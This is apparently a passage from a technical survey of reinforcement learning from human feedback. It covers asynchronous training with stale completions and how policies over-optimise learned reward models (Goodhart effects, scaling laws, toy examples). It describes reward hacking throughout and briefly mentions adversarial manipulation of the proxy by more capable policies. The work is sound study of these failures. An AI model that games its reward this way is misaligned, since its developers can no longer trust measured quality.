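Ratios and clipping work better when the data isn't very old, so most asynchronous systems also set a maximum age. ROLL Flash applies its limit $\alpha$ to each completion. When the trainer is at version $n$, every completion in its queue must have started under version $n - \alpha$ or later. The queue then never needs to hold more than $\alpha + 1$ batches, and the system doesn't generate completions it will have to discard. AReaL instead controls the average age within a batch, which lets some completions be much older than others.

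*RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Apple with two settings. $j$ determines how often the generators load new weights, and $k$ determines how old a completion the trainer will accept. RLAX counts the current version as 1, so on-policy training is $j = k = 1$. The generators usually load every sixteenth version.

The team trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, with test cases as a checkable reward. At $j = 16$, raising $k$ from 16 to 32 cut the average step from 75 seconds to 45, a 40% reduction. Both settings already allowed stale data, so this doesn't measure the gain over synchronous training. At $k = 16$, the trainer runs out of acceptable completions around the time the generators load new weights and has to wait for more, whereas at $k = 32$ it can keep using the previous version's completions until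 new ones arrive.

Reward rose by a similar amount per step at both settings, so the run with the looser limit was faster. But in another experiment, with a 3-billion-weight model and only 10 training samples, high staleness slowed learning so much that the run took longer to reach its plateau. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues advise testing the limit on each workload before a full run.

### How much accuracy stale data costs

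The main results on staleness do not all agree, and most of them come from tasks with checkable rewards.

| Source | Policy and task | Reward | Staleness tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | 410 million weights, summaries | learned | 1 to 16 updates per batch, up to 64 for some methods | large losses for PPO and RLOO, smaller for online DPO |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, maths | checkable | maximum lag of 2 or 8 | close to synchronous training |
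| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues | QwQ-32B, code | checkable | maximum age of 16 or 32 | similar reward per step |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30 billion weights, maths | checkable | 1, 2, 4 or 8 updates per batch | similar peak accuracy with the right safeguards |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, maths | checkable | 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch | accuracy falls as staleness rises |

The two studies of Qwen3-8B-Base conflict most sharply. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on two sets of competition maths problems fell as they went from 4 to 16 updates per batch, with GRPO and with two related methods. Lu and colleagues saw only minimal differences between synchronous training and asynchronous training with a maximum lag of 8, even with ordinary GRPO. One possible reason is that the typical lag in the asynchronous training may have been much shorter than 8, whereas with 16 updates per batch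 the average completion is always 7.5 updates old. Zheng and colleagues' result is easier to reconcile with a loss of accuracy, because they compared the highest accuracy that long runs reached, and stale data could slow a run down without lowering that peak.

Li and colleagues also propose selective importance sampling to reduce the loss. For each token, the trainer finds the largest ratio among the tokens that the old policy considered most likely, and calls it $M$. With probability $w_t / M$, it accepts the token as if it were fresh and gives it a weight of 1. A rejected token keeps its usual ratio. This adds about 1% to the time of a step. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the method raised GRPO's average maths accuracy from 49.1% to 52.6%. It helped at every level of staleness they tried, though accuracy still fell as staleness rose.

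They argue that the method leaves the gradient estimate unchanged on average, because the accepted tokens follow the current policy's distribution. That is true of the accepted tokens alone, but the rejected ones are no longer a random sample from the old policy, so the usual ratios are wrong for them. In the example with answers A and B, treated as single tokens, $M$ is 1.6. The trainer accepts every A and a quarter of the B's, and gives the remaining B's a weight of 0.4. A then counts for about 65% of the batch, compared with 50% without correction and 80% with the correct weighting. The method therefore corrects less than full importance sampling does, and its gains may come from less noisy updates.

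For preference training, the evidence supports a lag of one update fairly well. With that lag, the 8-billion-weight chatbot's win rate was unchanged with online DPO and was 52.6% instead of 53.0% with PPO. Copying longer lags from reasoning runs is riskier, because a learned reward model becomes less reliable as completions drift away from the ones it learned from, while a program that checks maths answers stays equally accurate.

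## How a learned reward is over-optimised

A reward model can rank nearly all of its training comparisons correctly and still give high scores to poor completions. Developers usually check it on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data, so the check measures errors on typical completions. A policy trained against the reward model produces more of whatever scores highly, including completions that the reward model overrates.

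Suppose 100 completions are equally good, and the reward model scores them with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero across the 100, but the top-ranked completion's score is on average about 2.5 points too high, because picking the highest score also picks a large positive error.

### Splitting up the lost value

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for how much value a policy loses by training on a learned reward. Let $r^*(x, y)$ be the true reward, and let $J(\pi)$ be the objective from the first section, average reward minus the KL penalty, computed with $r^*$.

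Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises this objective with the learned reward $r_\phi$ in place of $r^*$. Let $\pi$ be a policy to compare it with, such as the one that is best under the true reward. Then, averaging over prompts,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r^* - r_\phi\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[r_\phi - r^*\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi).$$

The first term measures how much the reward model underrates the comparison policy's completions, and the second measures how much it overrates the learned policy's own. The last term can only reduce the loss, and it appears because $\hat\pi$ is the exact optimum for the learned reward. Adding a constant to every score changes the first two terms by equal and opposite amounts, so only relative errors matter.

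Over-optimisation comes from the second term. The best policy under the true reward does not depend on the reward model's mistakes, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel in the first term. They tend not to cancel in the second, because the learned policy puts extra probability on completions with high scores. Xiong and colleagues point out that the second term is also hard to bound, because the same comparisons determine both the reward model's errors and the learned policy.

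Generating fresh completions does not fix over-optimisation on its own, because the same reward model scores them. Tang and colleagues found that the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the original data.

### A three-response example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is good, B is mediocre, and C is bad but the reward model overrates it.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
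|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.699 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 | −1 | 3 |

This reward model would do very well in a test where judges compare pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy. Only about two pairs in 1,000 would include C, and the model would correctly rank more than 99% of the pairs in which the two responses differ.

The target policy for training is the exact solution from the first section, which multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(\text{proxy reward}/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

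| $\beta$ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 53.1% | 45.6% | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 66.8% | 21.1% | 12.2% | 1.03 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 9.1% | 0.4% | 90.5% | 2.81 | −0.81 | 6.03 |

At $\beta = 1$ the exponential multiplies C's weight by 20, but C stays rare, and most of the gain comes from replacing B with A. At $\beta = 0.25$ it multiplies C's weight by about 163,000 and A's by only 55, so C becomes the most common. The mean true reward peaks at about 0.59, near $\beta = 0.6$. The mean proxy reward keeps rising as $\beta$ falls, so a developer who watched only that number would conclude that the last setting was by far the best.

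At $\beta = 0.25$, the first term of the decomposition is almost zero because the best policy under the true reward almost never produces C. The second term is 3.62 because the learned policy produces C 90.5% of the time and the reward model scores C 4 points too high. The last term subtracts 0.59, so the total loss is 3.03.

A reward model can easily give a very wrong score to a response that rarely appears in its comparison data. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) describes a case with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data compares the first two responses 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the third response's score rises, so a reward model that fits the data perfectly gives it an infinite score.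 Real reward models share weights across responses and are usually trained for only one pass through the data, so their errors are finite, but they still have little evidence about rarely compared responses.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Outside such toy examples, nobody can measure the true reward directly, and asking people to judge enough completions throughout a run is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" model, the InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion weights. It labelled 100,000 pairs of completions, always marking the completion with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

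They optimised the proxy reward with PPO, using no KL penalty in most runs, and with best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ completions from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the policy is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation against the proxy continued. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's average gold score to zero. The gold scores then fit

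$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. The $a$ term describes the early gain, and the $b$ term describes how quickly over-optimisation eats into it.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results well when they then tested it at $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. They found the reinforcement-learning formula by trying several forms. It probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

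To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b \ln d - b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*.$$

For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at about 1.8 when $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. If $b$ falls to 0.3, the peak moves to about 106 nats and the reward there rises to about 3.1. A modest improvement in the reward model's robustness can therefore allow much more optimisation.

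The formula also says how costly it is to stop in the wrong place. At $c$ times the peak distance, the gold reward is

$$R(c\,d^*) = c\,(1 - \ln c)\,R(d^*),$$

whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. A run that stops at half the peak distance has already gained 85% of the maximum. At twice the peak distance it keeps 61%, and at about 2.7 times it is back where it started. In the runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the updates. Training for half as long as the ideal would then cost much less than training for twice as long.

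These distances differ between methods. PPO moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same improvement or the same amount of over-optimisation. The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

Individual answers do not always follow the average trend. Gao and colleagues show the best-of-$n$ answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", ranked by a small proxy with 12 million weights. At $n = 10$ the top answer was the correct one, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From $n = 100$ to $n = 1{,}000$ it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times as high but a gold score of −0.34. At $n = 30{,}000$ it was a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. The gold model can therefore also score answers wrongly. The experiment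 measures the gap between the two reward models but not the gap between the gold model and human judgement, an omission that Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work.

### The same pattern in newer models

Experiments on current open models show the same divergence between learned reward and quality. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used reward model. Between steps 150 and 450, the learned reward rose from 51 to 70 with the paper's own method, DPPO, and from 37 to 45 with GRPO. Yet the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. Optimisation had helped at first, raising the length-controlled win rate from the starting model's 59% to 77% with GRPO and 81% with DPPO by step 150.

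*GRAM* (2025) and *GRAM-R²* (2025) both ran PPO on Llama-3.1-8B and tracked quality with a separate "oracle" reward model. With standard reward models, the oracle score started to fall early in training while the proxy score, which PPO was trained to maximise, kept rising. Both papers use these runs as baselines for their own reward models, so there was some incentive to show the baselines failing.

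In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies to write short stories with online DPO. Their reward models were generative judges, language models that read two stories and write out which is better. A judge with 32 billion weights, trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories, was the gold standard and labelled the data for smaller proxy judges.

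In one run, the policy and the proxy judge both had 4 billion weights, and the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating under the proxy judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its rating under the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. Each judge has its own Elo scale, on which a difference in ratings corresponds to a win rate. The proxy judge would prefer the later policy's stories about 72% of the time, while the gold judge would prefer the earlier policy's about 85% of the time. The ratings are noisy, so the size of the drop is uncertain, and ten steps before the end the gold rating was 577.

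The results from Raychev and colleagues support the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described, but they do not establish its precise shape and so do not confirm the formula for reinforcement learning. Raychev and colleagues did not fit a law in KL divergence because their surviving KL records had been smoothed and processed in other ways that they could not fully reconstruct.

### Larger and more accurate reward models

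Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion weights and the data at 90,000 comparisons. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same $a$ for every proxy, while $b$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. Larger proxies therefore gave a later and higher peak.

Raychev and colleagues also found that larger judges helped, even when the judge was bigger than the policy. With a 4-billion-weight policy and judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, the largest of the five judge sizes, 14 billion weights, performed best. Among judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-weight judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-weight one.

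It is less clear whether accuracy predicts how robust a reward model is to optimisation. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, however they had reached that loss, and found weak evidence for this. Raychev and colleagues found a clear exception when they compared judges that reasoned first with judges that answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often at every size. But policies trained with the direct judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons, and by the end of training they had fallen 60 points from their peaks on average, against 130 for policies trained with the reasoning judges.

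Accuracy also failed to predict which of two versions of the same reasoning judge would train the better policy. The earlier version, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the later one, with 82.3%. This is a single comparison without repeated runs.

Their explanation is that a mistake's effect depends on which pair the judge mislabels. In the DPO loss, reversing a pair's label changes the gradient by $\beta$ times the gradient of the pair's margin. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore push a policy in different directions if they mislabel different pairs. Held-out accuracy also covers human-written stories, while training depends on the judge's verdicts on the policy's stories.

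The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain than the finding that accuracy can mislead. The gold judge also answers directly, so it may share preferences with the direct-answer proxies. A different judge, shown pairs of stories, preferred those from policies trained by direct-answer judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons. One of these policies also earned high gold ratings despite an obvious fault, as 94% of the stories from its best-rated checkpoint began with the same line.

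### How much preference data helps

More comparisons make a reward model safer to optimise, but only above a minimum amount. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models that Gao and colleagues trained barely beat chance, whatever their size. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for random guessing, and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger models did not need substantially fewer comparisons than smaller ones to beat chance, but the researchers caution that this might be a quirk of their setup, since it contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

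They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point and learns from $M$ comparisons, its gain in true reward cannot exceed

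$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard deviations above the mean. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further movement cannot raise the limit and may only exploit the proxy's errors. Since $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of movement.

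A test of how the gain depends on the number of training comparisons, $M$, used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the gold standard. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ selection could reach with each proxy, with $n$ up to 8,192, grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for $\ln M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Only the results for the two larger proxies clearly favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$ over $\ln M$ statistically. The trend also held when about a third of the labels were reversed.

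If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 11%, a small improvement for ten times as many human labels. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted completions from a fixed model and never trained a policy. Their 2.3 nats is not a suitable KL limit for PPO, which uses KL divergence far less efficiently than best-of-$n$.

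### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion weights and saw no sign that the larger one exploited the reward model's flaws sooner, as a more capable policy might be expected to. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical.

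The newer results are mixed. Raychev and colleagues found that with a 4-billion-weight reasoning judge, the gold ratings of larger policies peaked earlier. The 8-billion-weight policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-weight policy around step 320, and two smaller policies at about step 460, near the end of the recorded run. With a judge of the same size that answered directly, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. These peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, so they don't contradict the older result. A larger policy may just move further per step. The number of steps still matters to a developer deciding when to stop training.

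### Noise and unfamiliar completions

Gao and colleagues connect their two constants to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects, in which the two most relevant types are regressional and extremal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Among completions with proxy score $s$, the average gold score is

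$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, each extra point of proxy score brings 0.75 points of gold score. The policy's gold score rises more slowly than its proxy score, but it never falls. The 100 equally good completions at the start of this section are the extreme case. Their proxy scores differ only because of noise, so selecting the highest-scoring one does not raise the gold score.

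Extremal Goodhart occurs when the policy produces completions unlike those in the training comparisons. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the comparisons, where extra length no longer makes an answer better. The overrated response C is a similar case, because the comparisons hardly covered it and training makes it common.

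The kind of noise in the formula can't make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and most of the $b$ term, to extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart affects $a$ by making the early gain in gold score smaller than the rise in proxy score. On this reading, larger reward models have a smaller $b$ because they score unfamiliar completions more accurately. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments did not separate the two effects directly.

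The classification has two other types. In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it, such as length when informative answers happen to be long. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their scaling laws might not hold for more capable ones.

Even independent noise in the reward can cause over-optimisation if extreme errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls very quickly with size, from heavy-tailed ones. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even under a KL penalty.

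A rough calculation shows why the penalty fails. Suppose the reference policy produces completions that the reward model overrates by $M$ points with probability $1/M^2$, and training raises that probability to one in 1,000. For $M = 10{,}000$, the mean proxy reward rises by 10 points and the KL divergence by about 0.01 nats. For $M = 1{,}000{,}000$, the reward rises by 1,000 points and the divergence by about 0.02 nats. The reward gain grows a hundredfold while the divergence only doubles, so for any fixed $\beta$, a large enough $M$ makes the change increase the penalised reward. If the probability under the reference policy were $e^{-M}$ instead, the mean proxy reward would rise by only about one point per nat.

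Kwa and colleagues measured reward models whose errors appeared to be light-tailed, and they prove that with such errors, loosening the KL penalty can make the optimal policy arbitrarily useful. But their guarantee can't cover errors that fall mainly on bad completions. In the three-response example, the largest error is only 4 points, but it falls on the worst response, and loosening the penalty makes the policy worse than the model it started from.

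## Whether on-policy training exploits the reward model more

Experiments so far suggest that training on older completions delays over-optimisation without preventing it, and that training on a fixed dataset over-optimises too. Older completions therefore make training faster but not clearly safer. On-policy training still seems an efficient way to find a reward model's mistakes, because every update samples completions from the current policy and reinforces the ones that score highest.

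### The feedback loop

The worry is that on-policy training creates a feedback loop. If the policy generates a flawed completion and the reward model scores it highly, the update makes similar completions more likely, and the next batch contains more of them.

In the three-response example from the previous section, the reference policy produces the overrated response C once in 1,000 samples. If the trainer samples eight completions for the prompt, the chance that at least one of them is C is

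$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.8\%.$$

At $\beta = 0.5$ the trained policy produces C 12.2% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 65%.

The optimiser can amplify the effect. Online DPO trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring completions in each group, so C is the chosen completion in about 65% of pairs even though it makes up only 12.2% of the policy's output. In GRPO's standard form, a single C among seven B's gets an advantage of about 2.6 whether the reward model overrates it by 2 points or by 100, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale.

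Stale completions slow this loop but don't stop it. If the generator receives new weights every ten updates, C's share of the training data grows every ten updates instead of after each one. Only a fixed set of completions stops the loop, because C's share then never grows.

Training on a fixed set of completions can lead to the same flawed policy if the reward model labels them. For a given reward model and $\beta$, the objective has a single best policy, and at $\beta = 0.5$ that policy produces C 12.2% of the time, wherever the training completions came from. In theory, fresh completions only change how quickly training reaches that policy, but speed still matters because real runs usually stop before they reach it.

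### Equal updates, equal divergence or equal time

Whether on-policy training exploits the reward model more can depend on whether the comparison fixes the number of updates, the KL divergence or the amount of time.

In the example curve from the previous section, gold reward peaks when $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, is about 4.5. Suppose two runs follow this curve, and each update increases $d$ by 0.03 in the run trained on fresh completions and by 0.02 in the run trained on stale ones. The table gives gold reward as a share of its peak.

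| Completions | After 150 updates | After 300 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 100% | 61% |
| Stale | 94% | 95% |

After 300 updates, the stale run looks less over-optimised only because it has moved less far, and after 450 updates it would also be down to 61%. A developer who compared the runs at 300 updates might wrongly conclude that stale data protects against over-optimisation. By assumption, the two runs are identical at equal KL divergence. They are also identical at equal time if a stale update takes two thirds as long as a fresh one.

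### PPO with fresh and stale completions

Noukhovitch and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they plotted win rate under the gold model against KL divergence for their PPO summarisation runs. Runs with synchronisation intervals from 1 to 64 all followed the same general curve, and those with longer intervals moved along it more slowly.

On this evidence, on-policy PPO exploits the reward model no more than stale PPO does once both have moved equally far from the initial policy. But the fully on-policy run had the highest win rate, so it probably hadn't gone far past its peak. The experiment is therefore a better test of the stage where win rate is still rising than of the later stage, where exploitation lowers it.

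The KL measurements are also approximate, because the researchers used the starting model's perplexity on the policy's summaries, which measures how improbable they are under that model. KL divergence also depends on how much the policy has narrowed its range of outputs. Suppose the starting model writes ten summaries, each with 10% probability, and the trained policy always writes the first one. The KL divergence is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, but the perplexity is the same as for the starting model's own summaries. If fresh and stale runs narrowed their outputs by different amounts, the plot might not show the difference.

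Response length in their chatbot with 8 billion weights provides another check, because longer answers are a common form of exploitation. The average response grew from 198 tokens before preference training to 286 with synchronous online DPO, and to 291 when completions were one update old. Both runs also reached about the same reward and KL divergence. A lag of one update therefore did not limit the growth in length, although some of the added length may have been useful.

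Two ways of using idle hardware changed the relationship between win rate and KL divergence. One is for the trainer to take two or three updates on the same batch, instead of waiting, when generation is the slower phase. With policies of 410 million and 1 billion weights, this raised the win rate for a given number of completions. However, the resulting policies had a higher KL divergence from the starting model than single-update policies with the same win rate.

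Sampling four completions and training on the best and worst, instead of sampling only two, made the summarisation run 2.5 times as fast, but the policy reached the same win rate only at a higher KL divergence. The difference shrank as policies grew but was still visible at 2.8 billion weights.

The three-response example suggests why larger groups might have this effect. When C makes up 12.2% of the policy's output, it appears in about 23% of groups of two but 40% of groups of four, and its high score almost always makes it the chosen completion. Larger groups push the policy toward high scores faster, including undeserved ones. The experiment doesn't confirm this explanation, because the policies had equal win rates under the gold model. The extra divergence may have come from changes that affected neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward.

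### Comparing KL divergence across optimisers

KL divergence is a reasonable measure for comparing the PPO runs because they differ only in the age of their completions. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare different optimisers, because a policy can change a lot without affecting its reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

Suppose a model opens half of its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly". If training makes it always use "Sure", the KL divergence rises by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, but the answers get no better or worse. Ten independent changes of this kind add 6.9 nats, while best-of-1,000 sampling can change quality considerably with a divergence of only 5.9 nats.

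Two policies can also have about the same divergence from the reference policy when one is better than the reference and the other is worse. In the three-response example, the policy at $\beta = 1$ is 0.14 nats from the reference policy, and its mean true reward has risen from 0.30 to 0.52. A policy that raised C's share from 0.1% to 5% and reduced the shares of A and B in proportion would be 0.15 nats away, but its mean true reward would have fallen to 0.24.

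Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another measure of how much optimisation has taken place. That only works when the runs share a reward model, which rules out a comparison with ordinary offline DPO. Comparing peak gold reward avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on any measure of distance. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the online runs reached a higher peak than the offline runs on all four datasets, so the online runs did not exploit their reward model badly enough to cancel the benefits of fresh completions.

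### Longer answers and weaker maths

The clearest signs of exploitation in a chat model come from the WildChat runs by Lanchantin and colleagues. Responses generally grew longer during training, which they attribute to the reward model's bias toward length. To limit the effect on their results, they used a length-normalised reward score to choose which version of each policy to evaluate. The growth occurred in both online and semi-online runs, so it is not evidence that updating the generator after every step was the cause.

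Chat training also reduced maths accuracy. The table covers policies trained with online DPO at $s = 1$. AMC23 is a set of competition maths problems, and GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval answers.

| Training prompts | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 |
| WildChat | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 |
| Maths | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 |
| Maths, then WildChat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 |
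| WildChat, then maths | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 |

Training on WildChat alone cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. When the policy had already been trained on maths, the same kind of training cut accuracy from 58.7% to 33.3%, which more than erased the gain from the maths training.

Exploitation could explain this if the policy learned a style that scores well with the reward model but causes more mistakes in maths. Ordinary forgetting could also explain it, because nothing in a chat-only run rewards correct maths. The penalty was also weaker for chat ($\beta = 0.01$) than for maths ($\beta = 0.1$), so the chat policies could move further from the starting model. Training on both kinds of prompt kept most of the maths gain, but that fits either explanation, because the maths prompts give the policy practice and the program that checks the answers penalises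 wrong ones, however persuasive their style.

Scoring the policy's maths answers with the chat reward model would be one way to separate the two explanations. If the new wrong answers scored higher than the old correct ones, exploitation would be the more likely cause. All of these policies were trained at $s = 1$, so the results also can't show whether offline training on the same chat prompts would have done less harm.

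A feedback loop can make training collapse even when the reward is correct. At the start of the maths runs, short answers were more likely to be right than long ones. When training became unstable, for example because the reference model stayed frozen, the policy's answers became extremely short. Reward on held-out problems also fell, unlike in over-optimisation, where the measured reward keeps rising.

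### Over-optimisation without fresh completions

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that offline training also leads to over-optimisation, which suggests that the feedback loop is not the main cause. They used a fixed set of comparisons to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. The training losses were DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar loss that stops widening the margin once it reaches a threshold. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each loss and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with the dataset's own.

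With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When the penalty on divergence was weak, policies with 6.9 billion weights usually did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest policy over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. A length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but it didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

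Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these runs well, with win rate in place of gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well as the formula. The fit therefore confirms that win rate rises and then falls, but not the exact shape of the curve.

Offline DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so its over-optimisation must have a different cause. Rafailov and colleagues point out that when the set of comparisons is limited, many different policies minimise the loss equally well. Suppose $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$ in one comparison and $y_2$ to $y_1$ in another, and a third response $y_3$ appears in neither. If the reference model produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally often, the loss is lowest whenever the policy also produces them equally often. The policy could produce each of them half the time, or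 almost never produce either and put nearly all of its probability on $y_3$.

They also trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. With each of the three losses, both sequences became less probable, and some sequences absent from the data gained a substantial share of the probability.

On-policy training has a safeguard against this kind of drift, according to Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. Let $\rho$ be the margin in the DPO loss before multiplication by $\beta$:

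$$\rho = h_{\pi_\theta}(x, y_c) - h_{\pi_\theta}(x, y_r).$$

When $\beta\rho$ is small, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx 0.693 - \frac{\beta\rho}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}.$$

The second term rewards a wider margin, and the third discourages the margin from growing too large. If the current policy generated both completions, and the gradient treats those samples as fixed, then on average

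$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\Big] = 2\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The squared term therefore acts as a KL penalty in on-policy training. When the completions come from the reference model, the term only approximates a KL penalty, and only while the policy stays close to that model.

In the three-response example, suppose the policy halves the probabilities of A and B and gives the rest to C, whose probability rises from 0.1% to about 50%. The KL divergence is then about 2.8 nats. Because A and B have shrunk by the same factor, the margin between them is still zero, and an offline loss on A–B pairs has not changed. If the policy generates new pairs, about half of them compare C with A or B. These pairs have margins of about 7 in absolute value, so the squared term lowers C's probability.

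How far C falls depends on the labels. If they follow the flawed reward model's Bradley-Terry probabilities, training moves C from 50% toward 12.2% at $\beta = 0.5$, but toward 90.5% at $\beta = 0.25$. On-policy training can thus correct drift that an offline loss would miss, but it also keeps reinforcing the reward model's mistakes.

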